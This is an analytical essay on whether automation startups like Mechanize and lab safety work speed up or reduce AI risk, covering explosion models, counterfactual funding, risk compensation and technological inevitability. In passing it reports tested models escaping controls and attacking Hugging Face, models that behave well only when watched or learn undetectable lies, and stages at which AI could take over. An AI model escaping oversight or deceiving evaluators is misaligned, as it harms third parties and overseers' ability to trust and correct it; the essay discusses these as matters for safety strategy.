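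Software matters most once the explosion starts, because AIs doing research can improve it quickly, while people still have to build computers. A laboratory can use the computers that trained an AI to run many copies of it. In the model, a hundredfold rise in investment allows ten times as many copies. Those copies use up the remaining software improvements only about 3.2 times as fast, because their output rises with the square root of their number.

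If laboratories use up the investment pool three times faster before the explosion, peak progress in the model rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Once the model includes the effect of extra copies, the peak more than doubles, from 24 to 52. A pause that mainly stops software research has a similar effect, because it also leaves more software potential unused. If investment would have reached its ceiling before the explosion anyway, raising it early doesn't change the peak, and researchers get more time with more capable models.

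The author chose several of the settings arbitrarily and warned that only the relative changes mean much, so these speeds are not forecasts. The model also leaves out the human safety research that people lose when the explosion comes sooner, so it can't show whether a pause is good on balance. One reader objected that possible investment grows with chip production, so the model underestimates the benefit of spending early. Another pointed out that the technical speed limit matters only if nobody controls development, and that a pause might give governments and laboratories time to establish control.

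The model's implications for Mechanize are also ambiguous. Training tasks that get more capability from the same computers use up software potential early, which should lower the peak. If revenue from the resulting products funds much larger computers, the peak could rise instead.

### Criticism of Mechanize

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI and is very worried about it, argued that the size of the harm depends on how soon AI far beyond human ability arrives. He accepted that if it is a long way off, automating ordinary jobs might mostly bring everyday benefits, and speeding up that automation could make sense. If it is near, the same training data leaves less time to prepare. A company would then have to choose its tasks very carefully to help with ordinary work without also making models more capable in general. He was no longer worried about extra money going into AI, and cared more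 about which abilities a company helps to develop.

The founders expect that, after automation, AI systems will peacefully acquire a growing share of the world's resources through trade. Mowshowitz also asked why systems that already controlled most of the economy would leave the rest to people, or maintain the public goods that people need to survive. Owning capital may not protect people, because property rights have never been secure over the long run and would probably be even less secure for owners much weaker than the AI systems around them. This is a serious objection to Erdil's account, in which income from capital replaces wages.

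On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, one critic asked why the founders didn't wait, since AI was already advancing very fast and they could have started the company later if progress stalled. This argument has some force even for people unsure whether speed is good, because they can add speed later but can't take it back. It has less force for Barnett, who counts the deaths during the wait as a large and certain harm.

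One commenter also thought the founders should have given some weight to cooperating with others in their field, whatever they believed about the benefits of speed. Conjecture argues more generally that one group can speed up AI without anyone else's agreement. Suppose ten groups share the same goals, speeding up would in fact be harmful, and each group has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. People with shared goals therefore have good reason to check their judgement against one another's. This argument applies less well to Barnett, because he and his critics disagree partly about what they should value.

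Trust is a separate question. The day after Mechanize launched, a forum user worried that it would repeat what happened with Anthropic, whose founders had talked about safety and went on to build more capable models. An Anthropic employee answered that the cases were different, because Anthropic had set out to make AI go well, while Mechanize mostly claimed no altruistic purpose. *What just happened?* also bases its case on trust. Its author isn't confident that acceleration has been bad for the world, but argues that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. This criticism applies more to safety researchers who sped up AI than to Mechanize's founders, who said they would speed up automation and are trying to do so.

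Some critics suspected that the founders wanted money. One wrote that the main reason not to wait was to cash in on the AI boom. Another called this a straw man, because Barnett had given other reasons, but thought that even people with the founders' views could probably find something more effective to do than Mechanize. A third commenter replied that money can distort people's judgement without their noticing, but admitted they couldn't know whether it had here. Mowshowitz thought the founders' beliefs were enough to explain their decision. A financial motive would be a reason to check their estimates more carefully, but it wouldn't change how far their work moves the date of advanced AI.

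Conjecture asks for the same extra care with any argument for speeding up AI, because money and prestige reward people for finding them. Shah replied that this didn't match his experience among alignment researchers, who felt uneasy about contributing to a catastrophe and whose colleagues pressed them to avoid capabilities work. Both can be right, because incentives differ between jobs. An engineer with a large salary offer from Mechanize has more reason to distrust an argument for speed than an academic who would lose friends by accepting it.

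### Safety work that people drop for fear of speed

Worry about speed can itself do harm. The forum user 307th complained in *307th's Shortform* that the alignment community had become concerned about when advanced AI arrives instead of how dangerous it is. People who share this complaint point out that if worried researchers refuse to join laboratories, the laboratories will carry on with fewer staff who care about the risk. Researchers who keep results to themselves also slow down colleagues who could have built on them. One writer argued that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about speed altogether, because fear makes them dismiss an uncertain benefit to safety while believing an equally uncertain story about harm.

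A commenter replied that researchers should weigh speed case by case, since some projects bring advanced AI forward a lot for almost no gain in safety. To limit the harm from publishing, he suggested that safety researchers could privately study an idea that developers need in order to build advanced AI, then publish the work that depends on it once someone else has made the idea public. Less is lost this way than by abandoning the work, although colleagues can't help improve it until it is published.

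As a rough test, suppose that a year's preparation lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points. An hour's preparation then lowers it by about one in 440,000. A safety project that brings AI forward by an hour is worth doing if its results lower the risk by more than that, and a researcher who drops it because it adds any speed is making a mistake. The test is much harder to pass for an engineer whose coding tasks bring AI forward by an hour, unless those tasks also make AI safer.

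## The case for doing what laboratories underfund

People who favour underfunded work argue that researchers have less impact when they do what companies would pay for anyway. Laboratories will fund plenty of automation, but also some alignment work, since customers don't want a product that ignores instructions or leaks their data. A researcher who does that kind of alignment work may change as little as an engineer at Mechanize. Both might do more good by working on problems that no company has much reason to solve.

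### How much safety a laboratory buys

A laboratory that cared only about profit would fund safety until the last dollar spent on it earned as much as the last dollar spent on capability. It would therefore have a strong reason to prevent failures that would embarrass it or drive customers away, but much less reason to prevent harm to people who would never pay it anything, because that harm is an externality.

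In this invented example, every project costs $10 million, and the last capability project the laboratory funds earns it $15 million.

| Safety project | Value to the laboratory | Value to everybody, including the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a coding agent from deleting customers' files | $30 million | $40 million |
| Stop a chat model from revealing private data | $18 million | $50 million |
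| Find out whether a model behaves well only when watched | $8 million | $200 million |
| Work out how to align models far more capable than people | $1 million | $500 million |

The laboratory pays for the work on deleted files and private data because each project earns it more than $15 million. It leaves the other two undone, although they are worth far more to the world. If an outside researcher solves the data problem and gives the laboratory her solution, customers' data is no safer than it would have been, and the laboratory has $10 million more to spend on capability. If she instead finds out whether the model behaves well only when watched, the world gains $200 million that it would otherwise have missed.

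Outsiders can also change what the laboratory does without doing the research themselves. The laboratory wants at least $1.50 back for each dollar it spends. If a charity paid $4.7 million towards the test for hidden misbehaviour, the laboratory's cost would fall to $5.3 million, and a return of $8 million would be enough. A law that made the laboratory pay for $7 million more of the harm from such misbehaviour would also make the test worth funding, without the charity's money.

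Suppose the total benefit of spending s on safety is B × ln(s), so that every doubling of spending adds the same amount. If a laboratory receives a share θ of the benefit and could earn r on its last dollar of capability work, it spends on safety until θB/s = r, which gives s = θB/r. The best amount for everybody would be B/r, so a laboratory that receives a tenth of the benefit spends a tenth of that amount.

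Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million when the ideal is $1 billion. If donors supply $20 million of work that the laboratory can use, it needs to spend only $80 million of its own, and the total stays at $100 million. Donors would have to spend more than $100 million before they raised the total.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines the assumption that developers pick safety measures by comparing the safety gained with the cost, and points out that they don't necessarily do so. A laboratory might instead have a fixed safety budget that its leaders promised or its staff demanded. Suppose this budget is $20 million. If an outsider solves the data problem, the laboratory still has $10 million for safety and may use it to test for hidden misbehaviour. The outsider's work is then worth $200 million, whereas it was worth nothing when the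 laboratory cared only about profit. Whether useful but profitable safety work has any impact therefore depends on how laboratories set their budgets.

### Safety work that pays for itself

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped its controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported. A writer on the EA Forum later argued that this and similar incidents had given companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. Failures can bring lawsuits and regulation, and a reputation for safety helps a brand. The writer concluded that someone who trains models to refuse harmful requests therefore has roughly no impact through the work itself, because the company would have paid someone else to do it.

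The writer applied the same reasoning to outside researchers whose results are useful to companies, and to the donors who support them. The researchers' work may even do slight harm, because a published safety method saves money for every laboratory that adopts it, and the laboratories will probably spend most of the savings on capability. The writer didn't think this mattered much, since safety budgets are small.

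Safety staff at laboratories can still be useful, even if these arguments are right. The writer thought it important that people who care about extinction do this work, because a company might otherwise hide its models' faults and end up with deceptive AI. Suppose a model sometimes lies, and its developers punish every lie they catch. The model may become honest, or it may learn to tell only lies that they can't catch. Both outcomes improve the laboratory's test results, so a researcher who only wants good results has little reason to check which one occurred.

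Even if companies respond to incentives, their response may not completely cancel an outsider's work. Good safety researchers are scarce, and a laboratory that wants ten may find only seven. An eighth then adds to the total even if all her work is profitable. If an outsider finds a fix eight months before a laboratory would have, her impact is eight months of safer models. That gain is small if the fault only annoys customers, but large if those months include the first models that could cause a disaster.

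It is also hard to know what companies would have done anyway. For example, in a discussion of the EA Forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter argued that companies would probably have funded interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, without any AI safety movement, because customers don't want a black box. But customers have bought language models in huge numbers while nobody could explain most of what happened inside them, so their dislike of black boxes may not have been strong enough to make companies fund much research.

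The writer limits the claim to recent work. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to fund research that bears on extinction, so earlier donors mostly weren't replacing anyone else's money. The argument gets stronger as failures cost companies more. Donors should be more wary in 2026 than in 2020 of funding a project that a laboratory might finish by itself within a couple of months.

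### Whether visible failures do good

The same EA Forum writer also argued that successful safety work can lead others to do less of it. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, and they respond with more safety effort. That effort reduces failures, people worry less, and effort falls again, a cycle the writer compares to a thermostat. If a donor pays for work that prevents visible failures, companies and governments may reduce their own efforts by about as much as the donor has contributed.

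This can leave people worse off if AI eventually becomes able to take over, because the next failure might then be a takeover. The writer therefore distinguishes three stages. At present, AI systems perhaps couldn't take over even if nobody took special precautions, so failures can serve as warnings. Later, they will be able to take over unless precautions stop them. Eventually, they will be able to take over whatever people do, and the outcome will depend on whether they are aligned.

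The advice covers both which safety methods to fund and when to use them. AI control, for example, uses precautions to limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. The writer would like researchers to develop these precautions now, perhaps in secret, and laboratories to use them only when AI could otherwise take over. Tests that expose misaligned behaviour raise awareness, but they can also prevent a more convincing failure by catching a problem while it is small. These tests look mostly good to the writer once AI could take over without precautions.

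Following this advice would take a good deal of knowledge. Nobody can say exactly when AI will become able to take over, and the writer allows that it could be soon. A laboratory that waits for the right moment to introduce its precautions might miss it, and precautions untested in practice are likely to have faults. The writer also accepts that leaving small problems alone could cause minor failures early on, and that these could prompt enough safety work to prevent the larger failures that might have led to a treaty.

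The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that visible failures change what politicians do. Soon afterwards, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, quoted Lieu citing the incident as an example of what the bill should address. But introducing a bill is easy, and a 15-page proposal is far from being an enforced law. The title of Platformer's report also suggests that some people were not persuaded.

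In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture discussed how much effect such failures would have. Christiano expected warnings such as failed attempts by AI systems to seize control, and thought they would convince the leading laboratories. He guessed that concern would delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and expected a delay of one to two years in a typical case where things were going badly. Alfour doubted that bad behaviour in tests would impress anyone, and thought a capable system wouldn't misbehave outside tests until it had enough power to succeed. The 2026 incident counts somewhat against Alfour's view, because the models attacked a real company long before they could have taken over, although they weren't trying to take over.

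As an invented example, assume again that a year's preparation lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points, and that a serious incident would raise the chance of getting that year by five points. The incident then lowers the risk of extinction by one in 1,000. A safety project that makes the incident ten points less likely gives up a tenth of that reduction, or one in 10,000, which is as harmful as bringing AI forward by about 44 hours. A project that does much for the safety of later, more dangerous models could easily make up for this loss, but one that only makes present models look better might not.

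The calculation leaves out the people hurt in the incident, and it assumes that a frightened government would respond sensibly. The government might instead take over AI development and build the same systems in secret. Warnings can also keep people alert without an accident. A commenter on Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* suggested telling people when a project lowers the actual risk by much less than they believe. A researcher can provide such a warning by showing that a popular safety method fails under pressure.

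### Work without a customer

Neither argument applies to most of the projects that the EA Forum writer recommends. One is ambitious alignment research, which aims at systems much more capable than today's, so companies can't sell the results soon and it prevents few present failures. Another is treaty verification, which develops ways for countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI, for instance by monitoring large data centres. The writer also recommends policy advocacy to get governments to act. The writer would fund two organisations in particular, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and thinks donors neglect advocacy much more than technical safety.

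A project isn't worth doing just because no company will pay for it, since companies also turn down bad ideas. Suppose only one in twenty ambitious alignment projects produces the $500 million benefit in the table and the rest produce nothing. The average project is then worth $25 million, still more than its $10 million cost, but a donor who chose badly could easily lose money. Alfour said in 2022 that funders find it very hard to tell good alignment work from bad.

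Christiano was more hopeful, because researchers can often test a method on models too weak to be dangerous. For example, if a method depends on understanding a model's internal workings, they can check whether they understand those of a current model. But a method that works well on current models is also more likely to interest the companies that sell them, so the projects that are easiest to evaluate will often be ones that laboratories would fund. A researcher who chooses an underfunded project will have more impact if she succeeds, but she will usually have much less evidence of whether she is succeeding.

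The writer admits that giving policy advocates more money would also have an offsetting effect, because technology companies would probably spend more on lobbying. The writer thinks advocates would still benefit overall because people distrust technology companies, lobbying has diminishing returns, and the advocates are right. Somebody who doubts the danger would dispute the last reason. A stronger argument is that if a serious incident makes politicians willing to act, they will look for people who predicted it and have a plan, and companies can't easily prevent that by outspending advocates beforehand.

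The argument that laboratories underfund safety work is strongest for treaty verification. A laboratory gains nothing from a method that would help governments limit its training runs, unless the limits also hold back its competitors. The work has value only if governments might one day agree to a treaty with such limits, but the chance of agreement need not be high. Each government would have good reason to refuse a treaty if it couldn't check whether the others complied.

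### Automation may be underfunded too

A supporter of Mechanize can use the same argument to defend work on automation. Inventors usually keep little of the value they create, because competitors copy them and prices fall. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001. In his calculation, an innovator receives about 7% of the gain at first, and this share shrinks by around a fifth each year. If the same holds for AI, customers will receive nearly all the benefit of automation. By the formula for safety spending, companies would then invest about 2% of the ideal amount in automation, and an engineer who speeds it up would also be doing underfunded work.

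Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy and half a century, so it may not fit AI well. Even if it does, 2.2% of the world's $60 trillion in wages is $1.3 trillion a year. A company that hopes to earn even part of that has reason to invest enormous sums, although most of the gain would go to others.

Competition can also lead companies to spend more than the benefit justifies. Suppose a laboratory pays $10 million for coding environments that make its model slightly better than its rival's. Customers gain $5 million from the improvement, but enough of them switch to bring the laboratory $40 million in profit that the rival would have earned. The laboratory comes out $30 million ahead, while the laboratory, its rival and the customers together lose $5 million. Mechanize sells in such a market, where several laboratories want the same advantage. A low share of the benefit therefore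 doesn't show that laboratories buy too few environments.

Another reason the symmetry with safety is weaker than it looks is that automation has paying customers, whom a company can charge for at least some of what they gain, while nobody can charge eight billion people for a lower chance of extinction. A laboratory with 5,000 staff employs about one in 1.6 million of the people whom such a catastrophe would kill. Its owners and staff don't want to die, and some would accept lower profits to avoid it, but the laboratory earns almost nothing for protecting everyone else. If the risk is real, laboratories therefore have more reason to underfund work that reduces it than to underfund automation. If Barnett is right that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, alignment work would provide little benefit that laboratories can't charge for, and the supporter's argument is the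 better one.

Someone who wants to speed up AI can still find work that laboratories underfund. Companies invest too little in general knowledge because rivals can learn from it without paying. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design that today's language models rely on, and OpenAI used it the next year to build GPT. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in the newsletter Transformer, uses this history to show how the best models moved out of universities' reach. Training a language model then took only a handful of processors, so a university laboratory could have made OpenAI's advance, but companies now build the best models in private.

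An engineer who published a better way to write graders could help every developer, including some who can't afford Mechanize's products. If each of five laboratories would gain $4 million from the method, none would pay $10 million to develop it alone, even though they would gain $20 million together. An environment that one laboratory buys for its own use spreads less knowledge. So even someone who accepts Mechanize's goal might have a larger impact by doing open research than by working there. By the same reasoning, published capability research is one of the worst things to work on for someone who thinks faster progress is harmful.

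### What laboratories have funded

In their 2022 discussion, Christiano predicted that laboratories would put 5 to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5%. They disagreed partly about what counts as alignment spending. Alfour said it was hard to distinguish from spending on public relations after a small accident. Christiano replied that Alfour would probably not consider much of the future spending to be real alignment. Christiano's broad definition includes the money a company spends on making its model follow instructions, which it would spend even if it had no concern about extinction.

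A promise OpenAI made in 2023 shows how hard it is to hold a laboratory to a promised share of its resources. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. It gave the task to a new team, Superalignment, which it disbanded the following year. One critic pointed out that OpenAI had promised the computing power for alignment, not to that team in particular, so it could refuse the team's requests without literally breaking its promise until 2027. The critic still thought OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise, and complained that the company disclosed too little for outsiders to check whether it was keeping it.

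The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of the total after four years. That is near the bottom of Alfour's range, although the promise had seemed to put OpenAI well inside Christiano's.

EA Crux Project's *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling* roughly estimates philanthropic spending on AI safety at $500 million a year, less than 0.2% of the more than $300 billion that industry spent on AI in 2025. Both figures are uncertain, and the ratio exaggerates the difference in research effort because much of the industry's money goes on data centres that serve customers. Still, laboratories and donors together would have to spend $3 billion a year on safety to reach even 1% of $300 billion.

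*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only 4% of corporate AI papers deal with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, or core business liabilities like coding errors and false statements. The profit model predicts more interest in liabilities than this, since lawsuits over some of these problems have already begun. Companies may be doing this work privately, because a paper about a product's faults would help the people suing over them. They may also be slow to protect their own interests, in which case even commercially useful safety work could have some counterfactual impact.

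Academics did only slightly better, with 6% of their papers in these areas, so working for a company can't be the whole explanation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* argues that outside researchers and auditors need data on how AI systems behave in actual use, which they have had to piece together from incident databases and old chat records. Laboratories have much better data and little reason to share it. An outsider with access to it could do research that would otherwise not happen. Transformer reports that companies and well-funded nonprofits do a growing part of the safety research that universities might once have done, so companies' priorities matter more than they used to.

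In a discussion of *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a commenter praised Anthropic for keeping its safeguards when the US Secretary of War demanded that it remove them, though a $200 million contract was at risk. The commenter took this as evidence that a company can make trustworthiness part of its commercial strategy. If so, Anthropic expected to gain more from its reputation than it would lose on the contract, and the profit model explains its decision. But a company that valued its safeguards more than its profits would have acted the same way. We could distinguish these explanations only if a company made a sacrifice that no later customer rewarded.

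Employees have had some influence because laboratories compete to hire and keep the few people who can build the best models. *AI safety has 12 months left* predicts that this influence will fade once laboratories sell shares to the public, as managers will then have to please shareholders more than researchers. If so, laboratories will behave more like the profit-seeking company in the example, and their researchers will find it harder to do work that doesn't make money. In that case, effort spent getting a laboratory to adopt rules could be worth more before its listing than after, provided that shareholders can't easily undo them.

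### How alignment work can add to the risk

Some critics think safety research at laboratories does worse than replace what companies would have done. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies to turn them into products. He adds that visible safety work helps laboratories recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians and customers. RLHF is the usual example of an alignment method with commercial uses. For the commercial effect to make such research harmful overall, all of the following must be true:

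- The research makes a product more useful or easier to sell.
- The laboratory would not soon have found something equally good.
- The extra sales bring dangerous AI nearer.
- The harm from having less time outweighs any lasting improvement in safety.

The second condition conflicts with the claim that commercially useful safety work would happen anyway. If a laboratory would have found a researcher's method without her, she deserves little credit for making the model safer and little blame for making it more profitable. A critic can't argue that the same work both changes nothing and speeds up AI. The only remaining objection is that she saves the laboratory money, which the EA Forum writer considered a minor drawback.

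Another argument is that alignment work can do harm by making a model safe enough to release. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby won't sell. If safety researchers fix that fault, the robot becomes profitable and the company builds a more capable one. If dangers shrink steadily as researchers learn more, each improvement also makes the later robot somewhat safer. But if the later robot has a completely new kind of fault, such as behaving well only during tests, the earlier fix makes the company more confident without protecting anybody. Alignment work is therefore most likely to do harm when the problem is very hard, developers don't know this, and early successes look like evidence that they have solved it.

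Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* gives a mathematical version. Drivers may drive faster when their cars have better brakes, and a laboratory may release a more capable model when it has better safety methods. Let C be the capability the laboratory chooses and S the amount of safety work available. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), and the laboratory's payoff is C + k if everyone survives and 0 if not. The constant k measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The laboratory maximises

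(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

which gives C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is smaller than k. The chance of survival is then e^(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive. If k is zero, survival stays at 37% however much safety work anybody does. The table uses k = 1, and its last column shows what happens if the laboratory can't build anything more capable than C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C can't exceed 3 |
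|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

More safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely if capability has no limit, because the laboratory uses the extra safety to take bigger risks. With a limit, safety work does harm at first and then a great deal of good. Trammell thinks aircraft followed the second pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from flying recklessly fast.

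Trammell doesn't claim that the effect is large for AI. One reader objected that laboratory leaders and safety researchers may want mostly the same things and disagree mainly about the facts. Trammell replied that the logic hardly changes if they disagree only about the size of the risk, but that it could change if they disagree about how much safety work reduces it. Trammell's model also suggests that the effect depends on whether a laboratory has capability it hasn't released. Laboratories in a close race tend to release the best system they can build, so safety work helps because better methods can't lead them to release a much more capable one. A laboratory that holds a finished system back until it trusts its safeguards does have unreleased capability, and better safeguards will bring the release forward.

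Safety work may also affect laboratories unequally. Another EA Forum writer argued that without regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt costly safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The writer considered the assumption that caution slows a laboratory perhaps the weakest part of the argument. Long tests and refused contracts do slow a laboratory, but methods that make a model more useful do not, and every competitor will copy them. A costly safeguard is therefore less likely than such a method to speed up the industry, but more likely to leave the cautious laboratory behind. Regulation that required the safeguard of every laboratory would remove that disadvantage, so researchers who develop costly safeguards have a reason to support the people lobbying for such rules.

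The career advice charity 80,000 Hours rejects Ellen's conclusion. A staff member replied that working at a laboratory can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. A commenter added that worried researchers can change a laboratory from inside, because an organisation's beliefs drift towards those of the people in it. The commenter thought engineers on capability teams might be especially persuasive, because colleagues expect safety staff to worry about extinction and can dismiss them more easily.

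Ellen answered that people should not treat this only as an individual decision. One researcher who refuses a post changes little, but if career advisers and the wider community stopped recommending the laboratories, the public would see that safety-minded people no longer endorse them. His argument depends on many people acting together, so it applies much more to an adviser with thousands of readers than to somebody with a single job offer. The commenter's argument also has a weakness, because a researcher who spends years among well-paid colleagues with a product to ship may adopt their view of the risk before they adopt hers.

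## Would automation arrive at the same time anyway?

An engineer who joins Mechanize can defend her choice by saying that automation will come whether or not she helps. She may mean that nobody can stop a technology with such large rewards, or only that another engineer would take the job if she didn't. Either claim could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

### The argument for inevitability

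Barnett and colleagues made the claim about technology in October 2025, in an essay that ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. Set out in steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Each discovery depends on earlier ones, so technologies come in an order that nobody chose, and people usually develop them soon after they become possible.
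2. If a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it will fail, though they may delay it.
3. AI that replaces workers will eventually have such an advantage over AI that only assists them.
4. Somebody will therefore automate the whole economy, whatever any one group decides.
5. Automation will do far more good than harm, so it is better to have it sooner.
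6. People who can hasten it should therefore do so.

The argument for the third step uses an example about cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fifth step, because inevitability alone gives nobody a reason to help. The certainty that an old dam will fail one day, for example, is no reason to drill holes in it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who largely shares the founders' determinism, criticises the essay for arguing at length for inevitability and giving only about a paragraph and a half to whether the result will be good.

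The fourth step is also in tension with the sixth. An engineer at Mechanize can bring cures sooner only if the date of automation isn't fixed, and in that case she shares responsibility for whatever else the earlier date brings. Barnett and colleagues clearly think people can move the date, since they want help to hasten automation. That position is consistent, but it means "it will happen anyway" is a reply only to people who hope to prevent automation forever. Someone who wants ten more years to prepare can accept the first four steps and still turn down a job at Mechanize.

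### Inventions with more than one inventor

The evidence for the first step begins with discoveries that different people made at almost the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, February 14, 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need special explanation.

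The gap between two inventors gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the world got the invention because of the faster one. For the telephone the gap was hours, and for aluminium it was less than a year. The gap can depend on which milestone is compared, though. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. But von Ohain's engine flew in 1939, nearly two years before Whittle's flew in 1941.

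Famous pairs also don't show how common such coincidences are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to cover whole fields. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that somebody else publishes first on about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in one database, the figure for 1999 to 2017 was 2.9%. Formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful US patent applications. If a scientist drops an idea and somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years is 54 to 67%.

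Most papers matter little, however, and important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the major scientific and technical ideas would probably be rediscovered if they were lost, but the smaller ones might turn out differently.

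*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 historically significant inventions from 1800 to 1970, searching for other people who had plausibly worked on each one independently. For 105 of the inventions, somebody else had at least described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and for 72, somebody else had succeeded or come close. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, by legal scholar Mark Lemley, reports that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies find near-simultaneous invention in almost every case. The rate evidently depends on what counts as the same invention and how close the second person had to get.

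According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton believed that when only one person made a discovery, others would have made it too if the first discoverer hadn't forestalled them. This is plausible, because scientists have little reason to rediscover what they can read in a journal. But it also makes his theory very hard to refute, since any discovery then supports it, whether one person made it or several did.

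More importantly for choosing a job, an invention can take decades even when many people attempt it independently and somebody is likely to succeed. In England and Scotland, inventors made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in America. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs sought a patent for its own, but he almost certainly couldn't have built a working one with the materials of his time.

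Simple arithmetic shows how much the size of the crowd matters. Suppose n teams work independently on an improvement, each would need T months on average to find it, and each is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The expected wait for the first success is T/n. Without one of the teams it would be T/(n − 1), so that team brings the improvement forward by

T / [n(n − 1)]

months. If T is 20 months, one of two teams brings it forward by ten months, while one of ten teams does so by about a week. Real laboratories are not independent, because they hire each other's staff and read the same papers. If nine of them share a mistaken idea, the tenth may matter much more than the formula suggests.

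### Societies that developed apart

Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs also had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the way vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

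Luke Drago criticises this view in the most detail in *Technocalvinism*, his name for it, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before anyone is born. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas without hitching them to anything. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made a machine of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. So a society can have everything it needs for a technology and still go centuries without using it.

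Neither set of examples helps much in predicting when automation will arrive. The founders count the invention of writing in Mesopotamia and Mexico as convergence, even though Mesopotamians were writing more than two thousand years earlier. By that standard, automation arriving in 2035 and automation arriving in 2135 would also count as convergence. Drago's examples come from societies without thousands of companies searching for profitable uses of each new idea and copying the ones that work.

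The Cold War is a closer comparison. The Soviet Union and the United States both had strong mathematicians, but they could not easily exchange ideas. Clancy recounts how Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician, was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. When contact became easier, a Soviet colleague could help him because mathematicians there had worked extensively on such problems. This suggests that two capable groups with the same textbooks can differ by decades on particular results. We know less about whether the gap would be as large for the most important results.

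Clancy's essay *Are technologies inevitable* first makes the case that small accidents could send technology down very different paths, because existing ideas can combine in so many ways that people will only ever try a small fraction of them. Clancy then qualifies this claim, since the useful combinations may be few and inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead for them. On this view, powerful machines would probably have been invented anyway, though they could have been quite different from the ones we have.

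### The two years before GPT-4

The founders' only example from AI is OpenAI's GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's revenue that the computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The founders offer this gap of about two years as proof of how quickly invention follows once the conditions are right.

Two years is a long time by the founders' own values, though short in the history of technology. Erdil thought a one-year delay in full automation might mean 100 million deaths, so he can hardly dismiss two years as negligible. People who fear AI would value two more years of preparation just as highly.

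The two-year gap is an upper limit on how much sooner GPT-4 could have arrived, if the estimate from NVIDIA's revenue is right. OpenAI also needed money, data, staff and trial and error, and some of these take time whatever people decide. The gap may also have shrunk since then, because companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and are less likely to leave an affordable and obviously valuable model untrained for two years.

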